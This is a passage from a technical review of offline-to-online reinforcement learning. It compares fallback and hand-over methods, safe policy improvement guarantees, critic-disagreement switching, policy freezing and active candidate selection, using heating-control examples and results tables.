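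These results support the claim that Automatic Jump Start combines most of InAC's stability with soft actor-critic's improvement. They do not show that it is safe in every setting, because an average over nine settings can hide a large drop in one. Percentage gains also give more weight to policies that start out mediocre, since an agent that rises from 40 to 80 gains 100%, while one that rises from 90 to 95 gains less than 6%.

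All nine settings are simulated locomotion tasks, where a robot that falls over starts again without damage. The method avoids tuning only in the live phase. For the mediocre and mixed datasets, Wang and colleagues tried three InAC temperatures offline and kept the one whose policies performed best. A hospital would have to choose the temperature from its logs.

The jump-start variant with InAC and soft actor-critic is an ablation of fitted Q evaluation. It updates the guide in the same way but moves the hand-over by comparing average returns. Its smaller gain suggests that the new test lets a good learner take over sooner. However, the two tests also use different reference values, so some of the benefit may come from comparing with v₀ instead of the best previous result.

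In a second ablation, Wang and colleagues reduced the temperature of the guide, which keeps learning with InAC, so that it explored less. InAC on its own then improved much less, while Automatic Jump Start lost only a little of its gain. They take this as evidence that updating the guide helps. But the test changes how much the guide explores, not whether it learns, and no reported variant combines fitted Q evaluation with a frozen guide. In policy expansion, by contrast, letting the old policy learn had made performance worse.

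In the running task, Wang and colleagues also plotted the hand-over point. With the mediocre dataset, the new policy's share grew quickly. With the expert dataset, it levelled off at fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in each episode, so the guide still controlled over 90% of the steps. Much of the stability with expert data, and much of any improvement, therefore comes from the cautious guide.

### A moving guide and a single estimate

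A guide that keeps learning is no longer a fixed reference. The pseudocode overwrites it, so the original offline policy is lost unless someone saves a third copy. The algorithm keeps the original estimate v₀, but that estimate can't be used to control the building.

Letting the guide change also changes what the test measures. Suppose the guide's score improves from 80 to 90, and handing the evening over to the new policy lowers the score by 8 points. The combined policy scores 82, which is still above the original baseline of 80 because the guide's improvement offsets the new policy's losses. The new policy therefore gets still more time, even though the guide alone would now score 90. If the guide gets worse instead, the hand-over stops advancing, but the building stays under a worse guide.

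Discounting creates another difficulty, because a failure late in an episode barely changes even an accurate estimate of the policy's value. Wang and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that fitted Q evaluation uses the same value and the guide earns 1 point per step. The new policy matches the guide until the last 100 of 1,000 steps, when it earns nothing. The episode's total return falls by 10%, but its discounted value at the start falls by less than 0.01%, because a reward 900 steps away counts for only about 0.0001 of an immediate one.

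In practice, the estimate may react more strongly. In the pseudocode, F takes a state and an action but not the time, and the stored transitions do not include the time either. A running robot repeatedly passes through similar states, so low values after the hand-over can also lower the estimates for earlier steps. That could help stop a bad hand-over, but F would no longer measure the combined policy's value from the start of an episode.

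Even a suitable estimate needs an allowance for error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes off-policy evaluation as often high-variance or biased. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2026) calls it risky to deploy a policy based on such estimates alone. Automatic Jump Start compares two point estimates and computes v₀ only once, so if v₀ is too low, every later test is too easy.

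Suppose v₀ is correctly 80 and the combined policy is worth only 76. If the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4, the policy passes 16% of the tests. With independent errors, that makes about 16 passes in a hundred episodes, and h never goes back up. Requiring the estimate to exceed 80 by 6.6 points, a one-sided 95% margin, would reduce the pass rate to 0.4% but would also delay the acceptance of genuine improvements. Setting such a margin requires an estimate of the size of the errors, which fitted Q evaluation alone does not provide. Some conservative exploration methods instead use confidence bounds to decide when the new policy may act.

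## Returning to the old policy where data are scarce

Automatic Jump Start evaluates a whole episode with one estimate, so a controller that does well on mild afternoons and badly on frosty nights gets a single score for both. A finer rule returns to the old policy only in situations with too little data to support a change. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping identifies these situations by counting recorded examples, and it has a proven limit on losses. A policy-switching method from 2025 uses disagreement among critics instead and has no such proof.

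### Keeping the baseline's probabilities where counts are low

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) assumes a fixed dataset and full knowledge of the policy that collected it, which serves as the baseline. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline, not training a critic on its own estimates.

The learner first estimates a model of the building from the logs. For every state-action pair, it calculates the average reward and how often each next state followed. It could then compute the best policy for this model, but the estimates for pairs that occur only once or twice would often be misleading. If the valves were wide open on just one frosty night, when staff happened to keep every window shut, the learner would attribute all the extra warmth to the valves.

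Laroche and colleagues set a threshold N. If a state-action pair appears in the logs fewer than N times, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those logged at least N times in that state.

Suppose N is 50 and the baseline chooses among three valve settings on a frosty night. All the numbers are invented.

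| Valve setting | Baseline's probability | Times recorded | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% open | 0.7 | 500 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% open | 0.2 | 12 | 14 | 0.2 |
| 20% open | 0.1 | 300 | 11 | 0.8 |

The 80% setting has the highest estimate, but that estimate comes from 12 examples and may be high by luck, so the setting keeps its probability of 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to the 20% setting, which has a higher estimate than the 40% setting. This raises the average estimated value from 10.9 to 11.6. An ordinary learner would have chosen the 80% setting every time.

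Changing the policy in one state alters the values of the states that lead to it, so the learner re-estimates all values under the new policy, reassigns the probabilities and repeats until nothing changes. Laroche and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the best policy in the estimated model among those that respect the rule. If the baseline never shuts the boiler down on a frosty night and the logs contain no example of it, the new policy won't either, even if a shutdown has a high estimated value.

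The rule also preserves the old policy's bad choices. If the 80% setting had an estimated value of 5, the new policy would still choose it a fifth of the time. A relaxed version lets the learner lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it, so the learner would drop the 80% setting altogether. This version has no guarantee, although in most of the experiments it earned more reward and was safer.

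### The guarantee and its margin

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and V_max a known limit on the size of any return. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π_new) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] · √[(2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ)] − G.

The estimated gain G is the new policy's return in the learned model minus the baseline's return in the same model. It is never negative, because the learner picks the best policy that follows the rule, and the baseline also follows it.

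The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards, known baseline probabilities and logs that the baseline produced. The valve example breaks the last assumption. In 812 visits, a baseline with those probabilities would have used the three settings about 568, 162 and 81 times, so some other policy must have contributed to the logs. The rule can still be calculated, but the theorem does not apply to the result.

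That assumption matters because of how the proof handles scarce data. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow published a similar bound in 2016, but it requires enough examples of every state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues avoid this requirement by treating a stretch of rarely recorded steps as one long action, "follow the baseline until the next well-recorded choice". If the baseline produced the log, the log contains examples of where such stretches lead, even if each step within them is rare. This limits how much the model's errors can change the return of any permitted policy. The proof applies that limit once to the new policy and once to the baseline.

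The error term is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, so halving the error term requires a threshold four times as high. A higher threshold also lets the learner change fewer actions, so G tends to shrink, and at an infinite threshold the new policy is the same as the baseline.

### Two million visits for a 25-state river

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, worked out how much data a useful margin would require. In their test task, a boat on a small river earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall. It has 25 possible positions and five actions. The baseline earns 29.5, and the best policy earns 43.1. They calculated that guaranteeing a loss of at most 8 with 95% confidence would require a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair. (The formula gives about 2.07 million with their rounded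 inputs.) They left the method out of that experiment because it would have returned the baseline with any realistic dataset.

Much of this data requirement comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for the possibility that every action could lead to every state. Its logarithm makes the required threshold grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by rewriting an action with many possible outcomes as a chain of steps with two outcomes each. In the first step, the building either moves to the first possible state or continues to the next step, where it either moves to the second state or continues again, and so on. The threshold then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The rewriting exists only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same.

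In practice, researchers choose the threshold by trial and error. Laroche and colleagues used values such as 10 and 20 in their smaller tasks. In their 25-state grid, where no return can exceed 1, a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05 give an error term of about 128 (calculated here, not in their paper). The theorem guarantees nothing at such settings, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

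### What small thresholds achieved

In the grid experiment, an agent tried to cross a five-by-five board on which each move succeeded 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, and measured the average score overall and among the worst 1%. Ordinary learning from the logs beat the baseline on average but often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely. Baseline bootstrapping matched or beat the baseline even in the worst 1%, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten episodes of data.

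Another experiment used logs collected by a policy that moved at random, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still beat its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset contained 20 episodes or fewer.

On randomly generated tasks with 50 states, ordinary learning did better than baseline bootstrapping when the baseline was poor, since almost any change was an improvement. But when the baseline was very good, every method without baseline bootstrapping performed well below the baseline in the worst 1% of runs.

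A heating system with continuous temperatures never revisits exactly the same state, so plain counting fails. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a sum of similarities. A recorded transition with the same action adds 1 if it began in an identical state, less if it began nearby and 0 beyond a set distance. The neural network they trained this way beat the baseline on average at any threshold of 1 or more. At thresholds of 8 or more, it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of 300 runs. The same network without the rule did much worse than the baseline. The result depends on a sensible measure of distance, which was easy to find for positions and velocities but would be much harder for camera images.

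### A graded version whose proof failed

A sharp threshold treats 49 examples very differently from 51. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead uses a budget to limit how much the policy can change in each state. Moving probability to or from an action uses more of the budget when the action's uncertainty is higher, and this uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the action's number of examples. In the valve example, changing the probability of the 80% setting (12 examples) uses five times as much of the budget as an equal change for the 20% setting (300 examples).

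They presented this version as provably safe. Scholl and colleagues showed that it is not, because the proof assumes that uncertainty cannot grow too quickly from one step to the next. In their counterexample, a single action leads to one of n equally likely final states. Each final state appears in the logs about 1/n as often as the action, so its uncertainty is about √n times as high. At γ = 0.95, two final states are enough to violate the assumption.

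Scholl and colleagues' corrected version has a proof, which guaranteed a return of at least 21.5 on the river task. With 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of its policies averaged 29.6, almost the same as the baseline. With a million steps and a tighter error estimate, they averaged 35.4. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, so the researchers suspected that the bound is too loose.

### Whose performance the guarantee protects

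In offline-to-online learning, the policy worth protecting is usually one trained on the logs, but the theorem's baseline is the policy that produced the logs. If the caretakers earned 60 points a day and the offline-trained controller earns 80, a guarantee of at most 8 points below the caretakers allows the daily score to drop from 80 to 52.

A cloned policy comes closer to the theorem's setting, since it imitates whoever produced the logs. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, proved a guarantee for a baseline estimated from recorded action frequencies. The copy's errors add a term to the margin that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded episodes. For a task the size of the 25-state grid, that term would still be about 5 with 10,000 episodes, although no return there can exceed 1.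 However, in their experiments, estimating the baseline led to little loss compared with knowing the true one.

### Repeating the calculation during online learning

The theorem covers one policy computed from one dataset. An operator could apply it again after each month of live operation, using that month's data and treating the current controller as the new baseline. As long as the controller changed only between months, the guarantee would cover every day of operation.

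But the permitted losses add up over repeated rounds. With a margin of 8 per round, a baseline worth 80 could fall to zero in ten rounds. If each round has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one of the ten fails could be as high as 50%. Keeping the total loss within 8 over ten rounds would require a margin of 0.8 per round and, ignoring any estimated gains, a threshold at least a hundred times as high. Each round would also need enough fresh data to reach that threshold.

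Keeping the original baseline and pooling all the data would avoid the accumulating margins, but the logs would come from a mixture of policies. A proof would have to account for this mixture and for how early results influence which data the agent collects later.

Live data would at least make the rule less restrictive over time. The new heating policy still uses the 80% setting a fifth of the time on frosty nights, so it should collect the 38 examples it needs to reach the threshold after about 190 frosty-night decisions. Under the relaxed version, the probability of using a setting that looked bad after 12 examples could drop to zero, and the policy would then never collect enough data to judge that setting fairly. For this reason, Laroche and colleagues mention that the relaxed version may lose its advantage when data are collected in repeated batches. Neither version tries an action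 that the baseline never takes.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) consider error bounds over all state-action pairs intractable for online learning with complex inputs, so they limit the size of each update instead. The ratio of each action's new probability to its old one must lie between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action with probability 0.2 can move only to between 0.16 and 0.24. In a finite environment, no update lowers performance if every action starts with a nonzero probability, every state keeps appearing in the data and the learner knows the true advantages of actions. The learner then doesn't need the old policy as a fallback. A learner with an inaccurate critic doesn't know the true advantages, and for that case *Deep SPI* derives a guarantee that allows for the errors of a learned model.

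### Switching when critics disagree

Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana proposed a fallback for neural networks in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train one policy by cloning and another by reinforcement learning, separately but on the same data, and the second uses an ensemble of ten critics. At each step, their method uses the critics' scores to choose between the two policies' actions, as in policy expansion and imitation bootstrapping, but it lowers the score of the reinforcement-learned action when the critics disagree about it.

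Let a_RL be the learned action and a_BC the cloned one. Q_med is the median of the ten critics' estimates and σ_Q their standard deviation. The agent takes the learned action if

Q_med(s, a_RL) − f · σ_Q(s, a_RL) ≥ Q_med(s, a_BC),

and the cloned action otherwise. Suppose f is 1, and the median estimates are 12 for the learned action and 10 for the cloned one. If the critics' estimates for the learned action have a standard deviation of 3, its penalised value is 9 and the cloned policy acts. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the value is 10.5 and the learned policy acts.

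The penalty's weight f depends on how varied the recorded behaviour is:

f = m · [1 − exp(−k/σ_D)],

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the recorded episodes' returns, divided by the maximum return, and m and k are settings. (The paper writes α for k.) With m = 2 and k = 0.2, logs in which every day went much the same (σ_D = 0.1) give a weight of 1.73, while more varied logs (σ_D = 0.4) give 0.79. The reasoning is that uniform logs contain few alternatives to learn from, so the agent should rely more on imitation. When Neggatu and colleagues fixed the weight at m/2, the score on the expert walking data was 81, compared with 105 for the adaptive weight. On a mediocre hopping dataset, the fixed weight did slightly better.

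During online learning, the cloned policy stays frozen while the learned policy and the critics keep training. New experience gradually replaces the recorded data, and each critic update uses two randomly chosen critics to avoid overly pessimistic value estimates. As live data make the critics agree more closely, the penalty shrinks and the learned policy acts more often. In the example above, with the medians unchanged, the learned policy takes over once the standard deviation falls to 2. The shift follows no fixed schedule and can reverse in any state where the critics start to disagree again.

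### Results before and during live learning

Neggatu and colleagues tested the offline version on twelve locomotion datasets with five random seeds and on six maze datasets with three random seeds. These normalised scores show the range of outcomes.

| Dataset | Cloned policy | Learned policy | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, mixed-quality data | 36.3 | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Running, expert data | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
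| Walking, expert data | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| Hopping, expert data | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| Small maze, diverse data | 87.3 | 0 | 94.0 |
| Medium maze, diverse data | 0 | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Large maze, diverse data | 0 | 0 | 49.7 |

On most of these datasets, switching came close to the better of the two policies or beat it. In the large maze, neither policy reached the goal alone, but switching between them did about half the time, presumably because each got the robot through stretches where the other failed. The method ranked second overall in both groups of tasks, behind TD3-BC-N, which builds the imitation into training. TD3-BC-N's developers tuned it separately for each type of maze.

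Neggatu and colleagues used the same settings for all locomotion tasks. In the mazes, where only reaching the goal earns a reward, they measured variety by the length of the recorded episodes and readjusted k once.

The online results are learning curves, with a test every 10,000 steps. On the locomotion tasks, switching consistently outperformed the other fine-tuning methods compared. In the small maze with diverse data, it started near its offline score of 94 and dipped little or not at all, while the learned policy without the fallback collapsed and did not recover. The share of actions taken from the cloned policy fell as the critics' disagreement fell. In the small mazes, this share levelled off above zero even when performance was nearly perfect, so removing the cloned policy at that point might have hurt performance.

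These are test scores, not the returns earned during learning. But in the locomotion tasks, 10,000 steps can be just ten full episodes, so only a very short drop could go unnoticed.

### When the critics agree and are wrong

A count measures what the logs contain, while disagreement measures how differently several critic networks extrapolate from them. Using disagreement as a warning assumes that the networks diverge where data are missing. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same assumption about groups of learned environment models. Disagreement is practical because critics can draw on similar states without anyone defining a distance between states, and because it is in units of reward. A count treats an untried choice between two harmless settings the same as an untried boiler shutdown, whereas critics may all estimate that the harmless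 choice has little effect on reward.

However, the networks learn from the same data and usually have the same structure, so they can share an error. Suppose all ten critics value a boiler shutdown at about 20, with a standard deviation of 0.1, when its true value is 0. They correctly value the cloned policy's setting at 10. With f = 1, the shutdown's penalised value is 19.9, so the agent shuts the boiler down instead of falling back on the cloned policy. Even the maximum weight of 2 in the example above would lower the value only to 19.8. Under the count rule, a shutdown that appears in neither the logs nor the baseline keeps its probability of zero, however highly the critics value it.

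Something like this happened with the expert hopping data, where switching scored 37.8 and the cloned policy alone scored 110.6. Neggatu and colleagues found that such narrow data made the critics overconfident, so their agreement was a poor measure of how accurate their estimates were for states outside the data. This failure is awkward because a fallback is most valuable when the cloned policy is excellent, as it was here. Neggatu and colleagues note that critics can be trained to differ more, but this requires more computation and worsens results on other datasets.

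Scholl and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference between a penalty and a restriction matters more generally. They compared algorithms that penalize uncertain actions by lowering their estimated value with algorithms that restrict changes to the policy. A high enough value estimate can outweigh a penalty but not a restriction. Penalties tended to give better average results, while restrictions did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data.

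*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a different test that also depends on a critic. The performance-seeking policy keeps control while the critic's value rises by at least a set amount above the last accepted level. Otherwise the fallback usually acts, but the rule sometimes randomly lets the performance-seeking policy continue in case the learned critic is too pessimistic. If the critic is too optimistic and its inflated values keep rising, the performance-seeking policy stays in control.

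Long episodes give a switching rule more chances to go wrong. If it wrongly trusts the learned policy in one step out of a thousand, an episode of 1,000 steps contains at least one such mistake 63% of the time. Neggatu and colleagues give a similar reason for their weaker results in the larger mazes, where a longer route makes it more likely that some action takes the robot outside the recorded data. Once the robot is outside that data, the cloned policy has no examples to imitate, and the rule does not penalise the cloned policy's actions for the critics' uncertainty about them.

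## When the old policy is worth keeping, and whether to freeze it

Every design so far protects the offline-trained policy on the assumption that it already performs well. But offline training can produce a policy that almost never succeeds, even from logs full of successes, and such a policy would be useless as a fallback. Before choosing a hand-over rule, an operator therefore needs to know how good the old policy is, and whether it is more important to protect the logs than the policy.

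### The policy or the logs

Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning method keeps the offline-trained policy and discards the logs, while RLPD keeps the logs and starts with an untrained policy. In their study of three regimes of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that keeping the policy worked far better in a large simulated maze, but keeping the logs worked far better when a robot hand had to move an object to a target.

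They explain the difference by comparing the offline-trained policy's return with the average return of the recorded episodes, both available before online learning starts. The regime is superior if the policy's return is clearly higher, inferior if the recorded average is clearly higher, and comparable if a statistical test finds no clear gap beyond a margin of 0.05. Fine-tuning should then preserve the policy or the recorded data, whichever is stronger.

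The argument starts from an identity:

best return = stronger starting level + (lowest return − stronger starting level) + (best return − lowest return).

The terms cancel, so this holds for every run and can't be used by itself to predict anything. The evidence comes from experiments in which Li and colleagues trained policies on 21 datasets of locomotion, maze, kitchen and robot-hand tasks. They trained one policy on each dataset with each of three methods, for a total of 63 cases. The methods were plain cloning and two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, Cal-QL and ReBRAC. These four datasets show how much the starting levels vary, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy's level and 1 an expert's.

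| Dataset | Average in the logs | Cal-QL policy | ReBRAC policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, mixed-quality logs | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Moving an object with a robot hand | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Very large maze | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Kitchen, partly relevant logs | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

In the hopping task, the offline-trained policy is superior to the average of its logs with every training method, even cloning. In the robot hand task, the policy is inferior with every method. All 36 recorded episodes succeed, but the best policy trained on them succeeds about 1% of the time. In the very large maze, the policy is comparable to the logs with every method. In the kitchen task, the policy is superior to the logs when trained with Cal-QL but inferior when trained with ReBRAC or cloning, so the quality of the logs alone does not determine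 whether the policy is worth keeping.

### What the 63 cases showed

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned every policy for 500,000 live steps, with ten seeds per case. Two of their methods centre on the policy. One collects 5,000 steps with the old policy before updating anything, and the other keeps the offline algorithm's penalties during live learning. Two more centre on the data. Both draw half of each batch from the logs, but one keeps the trained networks and the other first resets them to random weights. For each case, they compared the better method of each kind, usually over the last 50,000 steps.

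| Result of fine-tuning | Superior | Comparable | Inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-centred method ended ahead | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Data-centred method ended ahead | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 cases (24 + 2 + 19), or 71%. Always guessing the most common result would have been right in 27. Most of the misses were close, and only three were the opposite of what was predicted. Two of those were locomotion tasks where the data-centred method won although the policy was stronger than the logs. The third was a task with rare rewards where the policy-centred method won although the logs were stronger.

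Li and colleagues attribute the mismatches to settings and implementation details, since they tried only a few variants of each method. The number of correct predictions also depends on the margin, and falls to 37 with a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.05.

Average return is a crude summary too, because it can miss how close a policy gets to the goal without reaching it. But it classified 21 of Li and colleagues' 27 tasks with rare rewards correctly, compared with 16 for progress toward the goal. Classifying all 63 cases by the offline critic's estimates was worse still, with 32 correct and 19 opposite results. This is a reason for caution about the switching rules in earlier sections, which use such estimates to decide when the old policy is better.

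These results are for performance at the end of fine-tuning. Early losses differ, as the next table shows. It gives averages for the 32 superior cases, where the old policy is the stronger source.

| Fine-tuning method | Worst drop, first 50,000 steps | Best gain, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Data collection before updating | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Offline penalties | 0.16 | 0.32 |
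| Logs in every batch | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Logs in every batch, networks reset | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Logs and offline penalties together | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Collecting data first was the better policy-centred method in 27 of the 32 cases, but it lost almost as much at the start as plain fine-tuning. An operator who follows the advice to protect the policy could therefore choose a method that performs badly for the first weeks, even though it ends well. The combination with the smallest early loss also gained the least.

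None of the six methods keeps a second policy that can take control, so the study tests jump-start and policy expansion only indirectly. In 13 of the 23 inferior cases, resetting the networks, which discards the old policy, worked better than continuing from the trained ones, so a frozen copy would have helped little in those cases.

In the inferior regime, the logs record good behaviour but cannot control a robot. On the robot-hand task, the recorded behaviour would be an excellent baseline, but offline training produced no policy that could reproduce it, and even the cloned policy never succeeded. In a hospital, the fallback would have to be the caretakers who wrote the logs.

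### When the logs are no longer available

An operator may have to delete the logs after offline training for privacy, licensing or storage reasons. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do with the old policy in that case. Many offline algorithms include a cloning loss, which pulls a model toward the actions in the data. If that loss stays on after the logs are deleted, the agent can only imitate its own actions.

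The models they studied are flow policies, which turn random noise into an action and can represent several distinct ways of acting. If half the caretakers opened the valves to 20% and half to 80%, a flow policy could output either setting. A Gaussian policy spreads its outputs around a single centre, so it would mostly produce settings near 50%, which nobody used.

The simplest of their three algorithms, implicit flow Q-learning (IFQL), samples 32 or 64 candidate actions from the flow model at each step and takes the one the critic rates highest. The frozen model therefore supplies the candidates, and the algorithm has no rule that returns control to it.

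Continued cloning can remove actions that the agent later needs. Suppose that on a frosty night the model proposes a 40% valve setting nine times out of ten and a 60% setting otherwise. The critic rates 40% slightly higher, so with 32 candidates the agent practically always uses it. The new data then contain only the 40% setting, and cloning them teaches the model to stop proposing 60%. If the critic's estimates later change in favour of 60%, the agent can no longer choose it. A frozen model would still include 60% among its 32 candidates in 97% of decisions.

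Narrower proposals also give the critic less varied experience to learn from, so it gets worse and selects worse actions for the model to imitate. Islam and colleagues found signs of every stage in this loop. Under continued cloning, the model's error on held-out recorded actions rose sharply within 100,000 live steps, and its proposals became less varied. The critic also became worse at telling states in good episodes from states in bad ones. Turning cloning off prevented the collapse, so continued cloning is clearly a cause, but the order of the steps in between is inferred from the curves.

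### What freezing changed

The two other algorithms use the frozen model differently. Flow Q-learning (FQL) trains a separate, faster policy μ by minimising

−Q(s, μ(s,z)) + w · ‖μ(s,z) − F(s,z)‖²,

where z is random noise, F the frozen flow model and w the strength of the pull toward it. The fast policy acts, and it can move away from F's proposals where the critic rates something else highly enough. Islam and colleagues call this pull distillation. The third algorithm, QC, works like IFQL but proposes sequences of five actions and chooses among whole sequences.

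The tests covered 35 tasks in seven domains of OGBench, a simulated benchmark. A robot arm arranged cubes, solved a button puzzle or handled household objects, a four-legged robot played football or crossed a maze, and a humanoid crossed two other mazes. Each agent trained offline for a million updates and then online for a million steps, with three seeds per task. Freezing the old policy did better than continued cloning with all three algorithms, most clearly with IFQL, and often performed nearly as well as the usual approach of keeping the logs.

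On two of the domains, they also varied when cloning stopped. The figures are final success rates.

| Cloning stopped after | Arranging two cubes | Football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 live steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Freezing the old policy immediately worked best, though stopping the cloning late still recovered part of the loss. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate test with FQL on the same two domains, continued cloning ended at zero, while freezing reached 0.98 with the cubes and 0.30 in football. The football result had an error of 0.21, which is large for an average over three seeds.

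Two simpler remedies, changing the weight of the cloning loss (from a tenth to ten times its usual value) and clearing the optimizer's state from offline training, did not prevent the collapse. Collecting 25,000 live steps with the old policy before learning prevented a fall to near zero, but freezing the policy still gave much better final results. Freezing also worked with logs from human operators of mixed skill, and with a diffusion model in place of the flow model.

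Freezing did not help everywhere. When Islam and colleagues replaced IFQL's flow model with a Gaussian policy, performance stayed flat. FQL scored zero on both domains when they removed the pull toward the frozen model, since the fast policy then had no link to what the model had learned. The performance of ReBRAC, which has a Gaussian policy, collapsed whether or not they kept its cloning penalty.

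The ReBRAC result is limited evidence about frozen copies because ReBRAC has no separate model to freeze, so turning off the penalty left its only policy free to change. Policy expansion did benefit from freezing its old policy, although the logs remained available in that case. Li and colleagues also got smaller early drops by keeping offline penalties while training on live data alone, but 27 of the 32 cases where this approach did better were locomotion tasks with frequent rewards, where a narrow range of experience may do less harm.

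### A source of candidates is not a fallback

As in policy expansion, the critic chooses which proposal the agent uses, but here it chooses from many more. Suppose the model proposes a boiler shutdown in 1% of its samples. An agent that took one sample at random would shut the boiler down in 1% of decisions. With 32 candidates, at least one shutdown appears in 28% of decisions, and a critic that overrates shutdowns will pick it every time. The agent can then perform far worse than the frozen model would on its own.

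The same arithmetic limits improvement. A good action that the model produces once in a thousand samples appears among 32 candidates only 3% of the time, and an action that it never produces cannot be chosen. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) notes that this applies generally to choosing the best of many samples, since the agent may need a great many samples to find a necessary action that the pretrained policy rarely produces. FQL is less restricted because its fast policy can depart from the frozen model's proposals, though it is penalized for doing so.

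Islam and colleagues tested whether freezing a model trained on poor data prevents the agent from improving online. After offline training on two low-quality datasets, IFQL with a frozen model still improved on its starting performance. They suggest that the model had learned a wide range of physically sensible actions from the noisy logs, and that the critic could choose among them as it improved. A model that controls poorly can therefore still propose good actions. They also acknowledge that a frozen model may hold the agent back if the environment changes greatly, for example if the hospital adds a wing.

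*GSBR* (2026) also keeps its pretrained policy frozen. It samples actions from the policy without needing access to its parameters, so it can be used with almost any pretrained model, but the operator still has to find out how well that model performs when it acts alone.

### Testing candidates in live operation

That can be hard to predict from the logs. Bozkurt found that off-policy estimates of pretrained policies' values were often far off, though they tended to correlate with the true values. The first version of his team's method therefore used the estimates only to decide which policy to try first. The later version, in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, drops them and relies on live tests.

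Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai train 16 candidate policies offline, using four algorithms with two batch sizes and two learning rates each. The method then fine-tunes one candidate at a time. Each round uses 4,000 live steps for training and another 1,000 to test the updated policy. After giving every candidate one round, the method fits a straight line through each candidate's latest results and extends it a few rounds ahead. This gives a forecast f and a measure of its uncertainty u. With v* as the best result so far, the method next trains the candidate with the lowest value of

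(v* − f) / u.

This score is the gap between the record and the candidate's forecast, divided by the forecast's uncertainty. Suppose the record is 80. A steady candidate with a forecast of 78 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 1. An erratic one with a forecast of 60 and an uncertainty of 25 scores 0.8, and the lower score gets it the next round. The risk is acceptable because only the best policy found by the end counts.

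The results below are for a budget of a million steps, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy any candidate could have reached through fine-tuning scores 100.

| Choice of policy | Average over all tasks | Mazes | Hopping, expert logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no fine-tuning | 16.3 | −13.3 | −0.2 |
| Best candidate, no fine-tuning | 28.6 | 14.8 | 0.1 |
| One random candidate, fine-tuned | 64.3 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
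| All candidates, equal shares | 63.1 | 94.8 | 35.5 |
| Active selection | 82.3 | 97.3 | 92.3 |

In the mazes, the average offline-trained policy did worse than random actions, and in the medium-sized maze even the best of the 16 policies did. Fine-tuning still often improved such policies quickly, in many cases faster than learning from scratch. So a policy can be a good starting point for learning even if it performs too poorly to use as a fallback.

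The hopping scores call for some caution because other researchers, including Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana, have cloned expert hopping logs with excellent results. Each candidate here had only 200,000 updates of offline training, and the tasks and scale also differ from theirs. The table is good evidence that offline training can fail badly, but weak evidence about how often it does.

### What the testing costs

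Tests use a fifth of the budget, or 200,000 steps. Trying every candidate once takes 80,000 steps, including the training. For a heating controller that acts every ten minutes, that first pass would last about a year and a half, and the full budget about 19 years. Each candidate would run the building for five weeks, even if it performed worse than random valve settings.

The method does not count those losses, because it is designed to minimise the gap between the best policy it could have found and the one it returns. A disastrous month does not count against it if the final policy is better as a result. The method also struggled with a swimming robot and a four-legged one, where candidates showed little or no progress for long periods and the forecasts gave no basis for choosing between them. Its average scores over four seeds were 64.6 and 53.6, respectively.

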